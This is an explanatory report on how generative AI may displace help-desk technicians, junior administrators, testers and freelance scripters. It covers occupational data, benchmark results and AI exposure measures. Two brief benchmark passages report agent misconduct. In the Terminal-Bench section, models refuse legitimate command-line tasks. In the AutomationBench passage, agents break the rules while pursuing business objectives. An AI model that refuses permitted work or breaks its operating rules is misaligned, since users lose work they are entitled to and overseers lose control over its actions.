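# Generative AI and the displacement of less-specialised technical workers

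## Who does simple scripting and technical support

Generative artificial intelligence is software that produces new text, computer code, images or sound on request. The most important kind for technical work is the language model, which learns from large amounts of text and code and can then write short programs, find faults in them and answer questions about using a computer. Many people do these tasks for a living, including help-desk technicians, junior system administrators, testers who run routine checks and freelancers who take small coding jobs. They are less-specialised technical workers, meaning that their routine technical work takes months rather than years to learn. The question of displacement is whether employers and clients will come to want less of their labour because AI does part of it. Official statistics do not count these workers as a group, so answering the question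 requires defining carefully who they are.

### An ordinary day of requests

At a company with 300 staff and a small IT department, for example, an employee might mistype her password too many times and be locked out. A technician checks that she is who she claims to be, unlocks the account, sets a temporary password and logs the call. This takes five minutes, and the identity check requires most of the judgement.

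Someone in accounts reports that a spreadsheet macro has stopped working. A macro is a set of commands, stored inside a document, that automates a repetitive task, in this case copying monthly sales figures into a summary sheet. A colleague inserted a column the day before, which moved the totals from column F to column G, but the macro still reads column F. The repair only requires changing one letter, but finding the fault takes longer because the person who wrote the macro left two years ago.

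Suppose a marketing team has 1,200 product photographs that still have the file names the camera gave them, and wants each name to show the product code and the date. A script, which is a short program that automates a chore and is often used only once, can rename them. For each file, it looks up the product code in a spreadsheet, builds the new name and renames the file. The script might be fifteen lines long. A careful author adds a check that no two photographs get the same name, since the second could otherwise overwrite the first, and tests the script on a copy of the folder.

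The last request is about the contact form on the company's website. Customers send messages, but nobody at the company sees them. The person who looks after the site submits a test message, finds that the form still forwards everything to a former employee's mailbox, and changes the address. If the fault had been in the server code, she would probably have called a developer.

Atilim University's glossary of IT terms distinguishes an incident, which is an unplanned interruption to a service or a drop in its quality, from a service request, in which a user asks for information, access or a standard change. The broken form is an incident, while a new employee who needs an account makes a service request. "Support request" covers both here. First-line support staff take a request first, solve the routine problems and recognise which ones to pass on. Emory University's *IT Service Management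 Glossary* calls the transfer of a request to a team with more expertise "functional escalation".

### The people who do the work

Computer user support specialists, better known as help-desk technicians, do the largest share of simple scripting and technical support. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' career guide *Computer Support Specialists*, they diagnose users' problems, talk them through solutions, set up and repair equipment, and tell managers about recurring complaints. Some support the staff of one organisation, while others work in call centres and help households get their Wi-Fi working again. They typically need some college courses, but a high school diploma with relevant industry certificates can be enough, and new recruits learn much of the work on the job.

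Network support specialists work on computer networks rather than helping individual users. They test networks, do regular maintenance and trace faults, often under an administrator who handles the more complex tasks. They typically need an associate's degree, a two-year American college qualification.

Administrators run the computer systems. The official US definitions of occupations (Office of Management and Budget, 2017) include backups, control of user access, software upgrades and licences among their duties. Junior administrators get the more repetitive of these tasks, such as creating forty accounts before the start of term or confirming that last night's backup ran, and many small scripts are written to automate them.

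Software testers design and run checks on programs, record the defects and report them to developers. The job title covers both routine work, such as repeating a fixed set of checks before each release, and non-routine work, such as planning how to test a new payments system. Website maintainers update pages and fix forms on sites that somebody else built. Freelancers sell similar repairs, or a single script, to clients who have no technical staff or cannot get help from the staff they have. Workers with no technical title also do some of this work, such as an accounts clerk who writes a macro or a laboratory assistant who has taught himself enough programming to merge instrument files.

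Much of the research on AI and jobs concerns two further occupations that centre on code, computer programmers and software developers. Programmers mainly write and test code to specifications that other people draw up, while developers study what users need and design software to meet it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* describes developers as handing designs to programmers, but adds that some write the code themselves, so the two jobs overlap. Developers typically need a bachelor's degree, and so do programmers, according to the Bureau's *Computer Programmers*.

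The table gives median pay for May 2025. The figure for user support comes from *National Wages 15-1232.00*, a page on O*NET OnLine, the Labor Department's database of occupations. The figures for administrators and web developers come from the University of Central Arkansas' *Computer and Information Technology Occupations*, which reproduces official data. The rest come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

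| Occupation | Typical entry requirement | Median annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Computer user support specialists | Some college courses, or a high school diploma and certificates | $61,860 |
| All computer support specialists (user and network) | Varies | $62,890 |
| Network and computer systems administrators | Bachelor's degree | $99,130 |
| Web developers and digital designers | Bachelor's degree | $99,520 |
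| Computer programmers | Bachelor's degree | $100,390 |
| Software testers and quality assurance analysts | Bachelor's degree | $104,300 |
| Software developers | Bachelor's degree | $135,980 |
| All US occupations | n/a | $50,980 |

These medians cover workers at all levels of seniority, so a junior administrator will probably earn less than $99,130. The table omits freelancers because the official wage survey does not collect self-employed people's earnings. Office staff who write macros are counted under their main occupation, such as accounting or laboratory work.

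### Less specialised, junior, low-paid, low-skill

Discussions of AI and work often slide between these four descriptions. They pick out different people.

A technician who has worked on the same help desk for fifteen years is less specialised, because a newcomer could learn most of his routine work within months, but he is not junior. The boundary is rough. O*NET OnLine's *Computer User Support Specialists* puts the occupation in a band where workers usually need one or two years of training, including experience on the job. O*NET OnLine's *Computer Programmers* puts programmers one band higher, where most occupations require a four-year degree and workers usually need several years of experience or training. "Months and not years" therefore fits password resets and standard installations better than it fits everything a good technician knows.

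A graduate in her first job as a software developer is junior because she is early in her career, but specialised because she studied for years to enter it. If companies hire fewer graduates like her, that matters for understanding junior developers, but it is only weak evidence about help desk workers, whose tasks, training and employers may all be different.

Neither description is a reliable guide to pay. The median user support specialist earns about a fifth more than the median American worker, and the best-paid tenth earn at least $100,540, slightly more than the median programmer. The bottom tenth earn $40,980 or less, so a beginner in a call centre may still be low-paid. User support specialists also earn much less than software developers. Nine in ten developers earn at least $82,460, while fewer than a quarter of user support specialists earn that much.

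"Low-skill" is the least accurate label. When a caller says that the internet is broken, the cause may be a loose cable, an expired password, a faulty router or a single website that is down, and the technician has to find out which by questioning an irritated person whose screen she cannot see. Many of these workers are also well educated. Arizona State University's *Computer User Support Specialists*, a careers page, lists a bachelor's degree as the education level of 47.3% of them. The duties are better evidence of skill than the degrees, though, because many graduates take jobs that do not require a degree.

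### No official occupation for script-writers

The Standard Occupational Classification, which US statistical agencies use to sort workers by occupation, has no entry for people who write simple scripts.

Computer programmers are the closest match by wording. The Office of Management and Budget's definition of the occupation mentions "code and scripts", but it means the code that makes applications run, which programmers write from other people's specifications. A technician who writes a short script to rename files is doing different work. The daily work of user support specialists is a closer match, but O*NET OnLine lists sixteen tasks for them, from answering users' questions to installing cables, and none is writing scripts. The closest is modifying commercial programs for internal needs. Yet the same page lists PowerShell, Microsoft's language for automating administrative tasks, among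 the tools of the job. Some of these workers evidently do write scripts, but the occupation's employment total doesn't show how many.

The coding rules make the problem worse. Under the guidelines in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *SOC Responses*, each job gets one occupation. If a worker could fit in two, the coder should choose the one that requires more skill or, if the skill required is the same, the one that takes more time. Suppose a technician answers support requests four days a week and writes programs to a developer's specification on the fifth. Under a strict reading of the rule, she is a computer programmer. If an AI system takes over the programming, she becomes a support specialist, and the figures show one fewer programmer and one more support specialist even though she has kept her job. Agencies also classify trainees under the occupation they are training for, so an occupation's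 total cannot separate beginners from experienced workers unless the data include age or experience.

Requests for finer categories do not always succeed. The committee that prepared the current list, which dates from 2018, rejected a request for a separate occupation of web administrator because the work overlapped too much with that of analysts, testers and web developers, and because employers used the title for different sets of duties. Both objections would apply at least as strongly to script-writers. The government is now revising the list, and agencies are due to adopt the new version from 2028, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2028 SOC Revision*. Even if the new version included a better category, there would be no figures for that category from before language models spread.

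Every number about jobs, pay or AI use among these workers is therefore a proxy, and each proxy is inaccurate in a different way. Figures for computer programmers cover people with more formal education and more specialised jobs. Figures for user support include much work, such as handling cables and broken printers, that no language model can do by itself. Data from freelance marketplaces come closest to covering small scripting jobs, but they record contracts rather than a person's whole livelihood. Data on young workers include juniors at every level of specialisation.

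### Tasks, jobs and displacement

A job is a set of tasks, such as resetting passwords, that an employer pays one person to do, so AI can take over a task without eliminating the job. Imagine a help desk with eight technicians, each of whom spends a quarter of the week on requests that an AI system could now handle. Those hours add up to two full-time jobs, but they are spread across all eight technicians, and the manager decides how to use them. She might have the team clear its backlog or spend longer on difficult cases, or she might leave two posts empty when people resign.

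Only the empty posts would count as displacement, meaning a fall in demand for a group's labour because AI does its tasks. It can happen through dismissals, but also when employers hire fewer people or clients stop offering contracts to freelancers. If the company closes its help desk after losing half its customers, or moves it to a cheaper country, the technicians lose their jobs, but AI has not displaced them.

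Researchers often use a method called difference-in-differences to separate the effect of AI from other changes in the economy. They compare the change in a group affected by AI with the change over the same period in a similar group that AI has not affected. Suppose the number of help-desk technicians in a region falls from 500 before language models arrive to 440 some years later, a loss of 60 jobs. Over the same years, the number of technicians who install network cabling, which a chatbot cannot do, falls from 500 to 475, a loss of 25. If the help desks would also have lost 25 jobs without AI, the estimated effect of AI is the other 35 lost jobs, or 7% of the original 500.

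The method is valid only if, without AI, the two groups would have changed by the same amount. If higher interest rates hurt the software companies that employ help-desk staff more than they hurt cabling firms, the calculation would wrongly count the resulting losses as effects of AI. It would also overstate AI's effect if laid-off help-desk technicians retrained and took cabling jobs, because this would raise employment in the comparison group. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together in the years before AI arrived. A close match supports the assumption, but it cannot rule out a later shock that hit only one group.

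## Which technical tasks a language model can take over

A language model can most easily take over a technical task that is short, that the requester can describe in a few sentences, and whose result someone can check. Tasks are also easier to hand over if they draw on knowledge in public manuals and forums, require little knowledge of the particular organisation, need no special permissions, and do little harm when done wrong. Real tasks usually differ in several of these respects at once, so the following pairs are simplified to show each one separately.

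### Seven pairs of similar tasks

The marketing team with 1,200 product photographs can instruct the model in one sentence if every file name should show the product code and the date. If the photographs come from forty suppliers and each supplier needs a different naming pattern, the script is not much harder to write, but somebody first has to set out forty rules. AI saves only the time spent programming, and setting out the rules could take longer than that.

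Longer tasks are more likely to fail because a model can make a mistake at each step. Suppose a model converts a file from one format to another correctly 99% of the time. In a chain of thirty conversions, each using the output of the one before, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99^30, or about 74%. This assumes that the model never finds and repairs its own mistakes. Models often do, so the real chance of failure is probably smaller.

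An accounts clerk who wants a script to add up 3,000 invoices may already have the correct total from another system. She can compare the two numbers and accept or reject the script in seconds. Without that total, she would have to read the code, which she may not be able to do, or add up a sample of invoices by hand.

People have discussed Excel's faults in public for decades, so a model has probably learned from many macros like a broken one in an accounts department. The same fault is harder for the model to fix in a laboratory instrument's macro language if the manufacturer gives the manual only to customers. Uploading the manual would remove much of the difference.

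Knowledge of the organisation is harder to supply because people may not have written it down. Creating an account for a new employee is routine in a company where everyone gets the same access. In another company, temporary warehouse staff share one account, and only the two longest-serving technicians remember why. The commands are the same in both companies, but an outsider would probably set up the wrong thing in the second.

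Sometimes two tasks differ only in who is allowed to do them. A script that lists the largest files on the requester's own laptop could also list those on the payroll server, without changing anything on either machine. On the server, however, it has to run under an administrator's account, which an employer may refuse to give to an AI system. The employer could quickly remove that obstacle by changing its policy.

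A mistake in the same code can do more harm in one use than in another. If the photograph script overwrites a picture in a copy of the folder, the team can delete the copy and start again, but if it overwrites an original that has no backup, the picture is lost.

### Merging twelve sales files

With a chatbot that only writes text, the user has to run any script it writes and report what happened. An agent is a language model that can run commands, read the results and continue until a task is done. For example, a sales manager with twelve files, one for each month of last year, could ask an agent to merge them into one table and calculate the year's sales for each region.

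The agent lists the files, opens the one for January and finds three columns, named "date", "region" and "amount". It writes a script of about fifteen lines that opens each file, adds its rows to a single table and then sums the amounts by region.

The first run stops at the July file with a message that there is no column named "amount". The agent opens that file and finds that the third column is now named "total". It changes the script to treat the two names as equivalent, and the second run finishes. The agent then checks that the merged table has as many rows as the twelve files together, say 8,400, and that the regional and monthly sums add up to the same figure. Both checks succeed. The work takes a few minutes, and the manager does not need to know how to program.

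Suppose the accounts department renamed the column because its contents had changed. Through June it recorded sales without tax, but since July it has included a 20% sales tax. If sales before tax were $100,000 a month, the correct total for the year is $1.2 million. The script adds six months at $100,000 and six at $120,000, which makes $1.32 million, 10% too much. It produces no error message because the code does what the agent wrote it to do. The row count is right, and the regional and monthly sums agree because both include the tax.

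A technician who had read the accounts department's email about the change would have avoided the mistake, but a freelancer who hadn't seen it might have made it. The files contain two clues, the new column name and the jump in July, and a careful worker would ask the manager about them. Agents don't reliably ask such questions. Scale Labs, a research group at the data company Scale AI, publishes results for HiL-Bench, which measures whether agents recognise gaps in their information and ask useful questions. The best model, Muse Wonder 1.0, scores 79.67, and the next two score about 67 and 65.

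Even people who write tests for agents sometimes leave out a fact the agent needs. The instructions for one task in Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of command-line tasks, specified a database query in PostgreSQL, but the automatic checks were written for Spark SQL, a different dialect. An agent could therefore follow the instructions perfectly and still fail. Terminal-Bench (2026) describes how the organisers found the mismatch and rewrote the task.

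### When the cheaper script costs more

Whether AI is worth using for a small script depends on the price of the work and the cost of errors that nobody notices in time. In an invented example, a freelancer takes two hours at $30 an hour, with a 1% chance of leaving an undetected error in the script. The requester could instead spend 15 minutes with an AI system, at a cost to her employer of $40 an hour, with a 5% chance of an undetected error. The expected cost of each option is the labour cost plus the chance of an undetected error multiplied by the damage it would do.

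| | Freelancer | Requester with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 2 hours × $30 = $60 | ¼ hour × $40 = $10 |
| Expected cost if an error costs $200 | $60 + 1% × $200 = $62 | $10 + 5% × $200 = $20 |
| Expected cost if an error costs $2,000 | $60 + 1% × $2,000 = $80 | $10 + 5% × $2,000 = $110 |

AI and the freelancer cost the same when an error costs $1,250. AI is much cheaper when an error costs $200, and the freelancer is cheaper when it costs $2,000. The example leaves out the AI system's fee, which is usually too small to matter. In Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $0.50 and took a little over six minutes per command-line task, and most of those tasks are harder than merging sales files.

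A third option is for the requester to get the script from AI and pay the freelancer for half an hour to check it. If the check brings the chance of an error back down to 1%, the expected cost in the $2,000 case is $10 + $15 + $20 = $45, which is less than either of the other options. The freelancer keeps the client but earns $15 instead of $60. So when errors are expensive, requesters may still need a skilled person, but for far fewer paid hours.

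### Tests on the command line

Terminal-Bench is the major test closest to scripting and system administration. The agent works by typing commands at a command line. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task consists of a written instruction, an isolated computing environment, a set of automatic checks and a sample solution that shows the task is possible. An agent's score is the percentage of tasks whose checks it passes.

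Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark from May 2026, has 89 tasks in areas such as system administration, data processing and security. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists a best result of 91.4%, by Claude Fable 5.1. Since the May corrections, at least one model has been able to solve each task. The organisers then built a harder set because the leading models had become difficult to tell apart. When they released it as version 3.0 in July, Claude Fable 5 solved 33.8% of its tasks, compared with 83.8% of those in version 2.1. The new tasks include designing computer chips, writing formal mathematical proofs and producing engineering drawings.

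Leading models soon solved most of the harder set. In Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, which uses a revised set of 66 tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 64.1%. The order of the three means little, since Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* reports run-to-run margins of about three points for most leading models. Agents now have eight hours per task, and the strongest models rarely run out of time. According to Terminal-Bench, most runs that still end early do so because the model refuses the task or exceeds its output limit.

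For an office script, the 91.4% is more relevant than the 67.2%, and even the older set includes work that no help desk would do, such as training machine-learning models. However, unlike the sales manager's folder, the tasks come with complete instructions and everything the agent needs. *TerminalWorld* (2026), which introduces a competing test, warns that tasks in earlier tests often differ from what practitioners do, so high scores may not reflect competence at routine work.

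### Support conversations and system faults

The tau-bench family of tests covers customer support. A second language model plays the customer, and the agent has to solve the problem in conversation while following a written company policy. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a version about faulty mobile phones in which the agent can change some things itself but has to talk the customer through others, much as a help-desk technician does. Agents did significantly worse when they had to guide a customer than when they could do everything themselves.

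*MAD-OPD* (2026) explains that an agent scores only if the company's database exactly matches the correct final state at the end of the conversation, so a friendly explanation gets no credit if the account record is wrong. The total excludes conversations that crash, for example because the agent sends a malformed command, although a real customer would count them.

Models have nearly solved the phone version. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 first with 99.3%. A newer version about banking is much harder because the agent must find the relevant rules in a large, disorganised collection of documents before it can act. In Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking*, the best model, Qwen3.8 Max, scores 51.3%, and the next two are within a point. The two versions differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of company-specific knowledge alone, but it does show that writing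 the knowledge down is not enough if it is hard to find.

The 99.3% also warrants caution. *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the tests to Japanese, reports that tau-bench still contains tasks with no solution or no single correct answer, and that tau-bench's method of combining scores overestimates some models. Simulated customers are also likely to be easier to help than real callers, who may misdescribe the problem or be unable to find the settings menu.

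ITBench covers the faults that first-line staff would pass on to specialists. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) describes a version in which an agent receives a record of a failure in Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many computers. The agent must search the logs and alerts for the components that caused the failure. In one of the 59 tasks, customers cannot reach a shop's website because a network rule blocks all traffic to it.

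In Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, an agent that misses any of the true causes of a failure scores zero for that attempt. If it finds them all, its score is the percentage of the components it named that were causes, so naming one true cause and one symptom earns 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56.2%, up from a best score of 47% when the benchmark appeared in May 2026. Longer investigations did not help. In the May results, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took an average of 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 turns and scored 46%. Models that kept searching tended to report side effects of the failure as causes. The benchmark tests only diagnosis, not repair.

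### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name to measure how much remote work AI can automate. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark consists of 240 paid projects completed by professional freelancers from the marketplace Upwork. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and three human evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

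When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded in 2.5% of projects. The latest results from Scale Labs put Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 17.92%. Agents have improved quickly, but even the best still fail at about four projects in five. Of the early agents' failures, 45.6% involved poor quality and 35.7% incomplete work, and some involved both. Newer models make subtler mistakes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a commission to redesign a bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the three-dimensional model that should have produced the picture was crude and malformed.

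Much of the index is design, animation, architecture and audio work, so 21% is probably far too low an estimate for small scripts. The index also leaves out projects that require direct contact with the client, which makes it easier in one respect than ordinary freelancing. Its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, so even a very high score would not show that AI could do a whole occupation.

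In the index, AI was no less successful at tasks that take people longer. The Center for AI Safety notes that models finish some coding in minutes that would take a person hours, yet fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional does quickly. Within coding, longer tasks are harder for AI, so length helps predict which scripts it can write, but it is a poor guide across different kinds of work.

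Checking the work proved hard to automate. The same researchers built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators and adjusted it until it matched the evaluators' verdicts on older models. It then estimated that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 17.9% of projects, while the humans accepted only 6.25%. Spotting the fake bathroom picture required opening the three-dimensional model in the right program, which agents are bad at. A script that should produce a known total is easier to check, but a client who cannot judge the work herself may not be able to rely on a second AI system to do it for her.

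### From how-to questions to broken printers

The following list ranks common tasks using the seven properties and the test results. The order is a matter of judgement, and neighbouring tasks could change places.

| Place | Task | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answering how-to questions about popular software | The answers are public, and the user can try them at once without special access. |
| 2 | Writing a short script for the requester's own files | A few sentences describe the task, and a copy of the folder makes mistakes cheap. Hidden facts about the data are the main danger. |
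| 3 | Repairing a spreadsheet macro | Running the macro usually exposes the fault, but the agent may have to guess what its author intended. |
| 4 | Repeating a fixed set of software checks | The instructions state the expected results. Deciding whether a surprise is a defect can require knowledge of the product. |
| 5 | Resetting passwords and unlocking accounts | The procedure is short and always the same, but it requires power over accounts, and a failed identity check could let in an intruder. |
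| 6 | Fixing a small fault on a website | Models are good at the code, but the agent needs access to the live site, where customers see its mistakes. |
| 7 | Troubleshooting in conversation with a user | Agents do very well with simulated customers. Real users give confusing descriptions, and the cause may lie in the organisation's own systems. |
| 8 | Changing server settings or access rights | The work requires an administrator's permissions and often unwritten knowledge, and one error can affect everybody. |
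| 9 | Tracing a fault across several systems | The evidence is scattered, and a wrong diagnosis can look convincing. |
| 10 | Installing cables and repairing equipment | Someone has to be there and use their hands. |

The website fault ranks only sixth, even though models are good at the programming. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a popular web application framework. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, at an average cost of about $1.20. But fixing the contact form that forwarded messages to a former employee took hardly any programming. The person who fixed it needed a login and had to know that the employee had left.

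Employers can make tasks easier to hand over to an AI agent. A company could give an agent a tool that unlocks an account only after a separate system has confirmed the caller's identity, which would limit the damage from a mistake. It could also write down which staff need which access. Granting an agent wider permissions is riskier. On AutomationBench-AA, which simulates work across several business applications, the top-scoring model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 69% of objectives without breaking the rules (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Exposure scores, which estimate how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up, usually don't account for whether a particular employer has set up such tools and records.

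Hands-on work comes last, but an agent can still reduce the number of technician visits. For example, it can talk an employee through reseating a loose cable, though a technician has to bring a new one if the cable is broken.

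## How exposure to AI is measured for technical jobs

Researchers measure an occupation's exposure to AI by taking an official list of its tasks, scoring each one and averaging the scores. Studies of employment then use these averages to classify workers as either affected by AI or part of the comparison group, so errors in the scores can lead to wrong estimates of AI's effect on jobs.

The lists usually come from O*NET, which describes each task in a sentence.

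### Half the time at the same quality

*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, sets out a scoring rule that several later measures use. A task is exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a worker of average skill needs to do it at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped.

Raters put each task in one of three groups. A task is directly exposed if a chatbot alone would save half the time, as with editing a piece of code to a specification. It is exposed with added software if the chatbot alone would fall short but somebody could build a program around the model that would save the time, for example by searching the company's own documents. All other tasks are unexposed. The intermediate formula, which is the one researchers quote most, combines the groups:

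exposure = share of tasks directly exposed + ½ × share exposed with added software

The half weight accounts for the extra investment that the added software requires. Leaving out the tasks that need this software gives a lower bound on exposure, and counting them in full gives an upper bound.

O*NET OnLine lists the following five among the core tasks of a computer user support specialist, all with similar importance ratings.

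| Task (shortened) | Group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Oversee the daily performance of computer systems | Exposed with added software | 0.5 |
| Set up equipment for employees, including cables and software | Unexposed | 0 |
| Read manuals, question users and run diagnostics to solve problems | Directly exposed | 1 |
| Answer users' questions about hardware and software | Exposed with added software | 0.5 |
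| Install and make minor repairs to hardware, software and other equipment | Unexposed | 0 |

The labels for overseeing systems, solving problems and answering questions match those on NY AI Career Navigator, a careers site. The two zeros come from applying the rubric rather than from published labels. Eloundou and colleagues include a job adjusting and repairing equipment as an example in the rubric, and treat it as unexposed because more than half of it must be done by hand.

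One task in five is directly exposed and two in five need added software, so the score is 20% + ½ × 40% = 40%. The lower bound is 20% and the upper bound is 60%. Another rater might argue that setting up a laptop now mostly means installing programs, which software could do remotely. If she gave both equipment tasks half a point, the score would rise to 60%.

Published scores for the whole occupation vary too. Singulariki's *Computer and Mathematical Occupations*, a compilation of the human raters' scores, gives 67%, while Singulariki's separate page on user support specialists gives 0.6. NY AI Career Navigator puts the share of tasks that AI can help with or automate at about 75%. The compilation has these scores for the main technical occupations:

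| Occupation | Exposure by the intermediate formula |
|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 68% |
| Computer user support specialists | 67% |
| Web developers | 63% |
| Software testers and quality assurance analysts | 61% |
| Computer network support specialists | 54% |
| Network and computer systems administrators | 51% |
| Software developers | 45% |

All of them are well above the average for US occupations, which was 30% according to the human raters. Small differences between them mean little. Eloundou and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate the tasks, and it put only 65.6% of them in the same group as the humans did. The human raters knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations. They often rated a general activity without knowing whose job it belonged to. For example, casino cashiers and online merchants both "execute sales or other financial transactions", but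 the cashier has to hand over money in person.

The ratings also date from 2023. The rubric describes a model that can take in about 2,000 words and has no information about the past year unless the user supplies it. An agent can now search a folder of documents and run commands without custom software, so some tasks that got half a point then would probably get a full point today.

### Counting only the tasks people use AI for

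A task can be feasible for AI without anybody using AI to do it. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) therefore proposed a measure called observed exposure in *Labor market impacts of AI*. They work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and could check the 2023 ratings against records of what people use Claude for.

Anthropic counts a task toward an occupation's exposure score only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible, with or without added software, and Claude's usage records show enough work-related use for it. These records cover conversations with the chatbot and requests that other programs send to Claude automatically. Tasks that people hand over entirely get full weight, and those they do together with Claude get half. The occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

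Technicians at a help desk might spend 40% of the week answering questions, 20% writing small scripts and 40% handling equipment. Answering questions gets full weight if a program sends users' questions to Claude and returns the answers without involving a technician. Writing scripts gets half weight if the technicians do it together with Claude, and handling equipment gets none. Observed exposure is then 40% + ½ × 20% = 50%. The score would also be 50% if the technicians worked with Claude on every task but never handed one over. AI would have taken over two days of work in a five-day week in the first case, but none in the second.

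Some evidence supports giving automated use more weight. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reports changes in employment mainly in occupations where AI automates work rather than assisting with it. But the losses it reports are among workers aged 22 to 25, so this is evidence about junior workers rather than less-specialised ones.

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives at 70% and data entry keyers at 67%. Software testers are at 52% and user support specialists at 47%. Even 47% is unusually high, since the average is 7.7% and only 35 of 756 occupations reach 40%, according to *Which jobs are most exposed to AI?*, a chart of Anthropic's data.

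The exposure percentages depend on judgements about how much use counts as enough and whether assisted use should get half weight or, say, a quarter. Massenkoff and McCrory tried many alternatives and found that the occupations stayed in almost the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages. The ranking still depends on who chooses Claude, which is especially popular for coding. People who choose other assistants may use them for different work.

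### Why programmers score above support staff

None of these formulas includes the time it takes to learn a task. If a model can write a program in a minute, the task counts as exposed whether the programmer needed four months or four years to learn how to write it.

Programming suits a language model because both the instructions and the product are text. The rubric lists writing and editing code among its examples of direct exposure. Eloundou and colleagues also compared exposure with the skills that O*NET considers important in each occupation. An occupation where programming matters most scores about 62 percentage points higher on exposure than one where it matters least, with the other basic skills held equal. Critical thinking and science skills are associated with lower exposure.

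Exposure tends to rise with the amount of preparation an occupation requires. By the human ratings, it averages 26% in the band of occupations that need one or two years of preparation, which includes user support, and 47% in the next band up, which includes programmers. User support specialists are far more exposed than their band's average because they do most of their work at a computer, though they also do physical tasks such as carrying monitors and replacing cables.

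The 2023 ratings give programmers and user support specialists almost equal exposure, at 68% and 67%. Anthropic's measure of actual use puts programmers at 75% and user support specialists at 47%. Observed exposure can exceed the 2023 score because a task that needed added software in 2023 can now get full weight. Some of the gap between the two jobs probably reflects Claude's popularity with programmers, and some may come from people who are not programmers. For example, when a biologist asks Claude for a script to merge her instrument files, Anthropic may count the request towards the programmers' score because it resembles a programmer's task.

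Specialisation does not reliably raise exposure either. Software developers train at least as long as programmers, yet score 45% on the 2023 ratings, 22 percentage points below user support specialists. A likely reason is that developers spend more time finding out what users need and deciding what to build.

### Microsoft's measure and the official categories

Microsoft's measure draws on conversations with its assistant Copilot, mostly from 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics guide *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* describes the method. Microsoft's researchers match the conversations to broad work activities that many occupations share, whereas Anthropic matches conversations to the tasks of particular occupations. The Microsoft researchers take into account how often Copilot succeeded, and count an activity only if the AI did or assisted with at least a moderate part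 of it. They then link the activities to tasks and calculate a score for each occupation.

User support specialists score 0.3 on Microsoft's scale, according to Singulariki, which places them at the 95th percentile of all occupations. Both companies' rankings put user support near the top. The rankings can be compared, but the scores can't because they use different units, so the gap between 0.3 and 47% doesn't show that Copilot users do less support work than Claude users.

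In August 2026 the Bureau combined five measures into four categories of exposure: low, moderate, high and very high. Two are Anthropic's and Microsoft's records of AI use. The other three estimate what AI could do in theory. The first is the set of ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. The second is a 2023 version in which Eisfeldt and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo apply the same rule. The third is an older measure by Felten, Raj and Seamans, for which survey respondents judged whether ten applications of AI were related to the abilities that jobs require.

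BLS first converts every score into a percentile rank, the percentage of occupations that score lower on the same measure. It then takes the median of the three theoretical ranks and the average of the two usage ranks. For example, an occupation with theoretical ranks of 62, 80 and 85 and usage ranks of 94 and 96 gets 80 and 95. A clustering algorithm sorts the 831 occupations into the four categories by grouping those with similar pairs of numbers. For the 75 occupations that at least one measure did not cover, BLS estimates the missing ranks from the other measures and from the broad group the occupation belongs to.

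The top category has 206 occupations. TechInformed reports that they include web developers and customer service representatives, and *High-paying jobs booming despite heavy AI exposure* (The News International, 2026) lists software developers and data scientists. User support specialists probably belong there too because they rank high in both sets of usage records, as do programmers because they lead Anthropic's list. The Bureau expects employment to grow for web developers and shrink for customer service representatives, although both have very high exposure.

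A category is based on how an occupation compares with others, so it doesn't measure how much of the work AI can do. If AI became twice as useful for every occupation, the ranks would stay the same. For example, software developers score 45% on the 2023 ratings under the intermediate formula, so less than half of their work counts as exposed, but most occupations also score below half, and many score far lower.

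Comparing the five measures is a weaker check than it seems, because three of them depend on the 2023 rubric by Eloundou and colleagues and could share its mistakes. Eisfeldt and colleagues used the same rule, and Anthropic counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible. The theoretical measures also assume AI no more capable than the systems of mid-2023, and the categories do not separate automation from assistance.

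### From exposure to job loss

The argument that employers will need fewer help-desk technicians because AI can do much of their work sounds plausible, but it depends on four premises.

1. AI can greatly shorten many of the technicians' tasks.
2. Employers, or the people who need help, actually use AI for those tasks.
3. Employers can turn the saved hours into fewer jobs.
4. The amount of support that people want does not grow enough to fill the saved hours.

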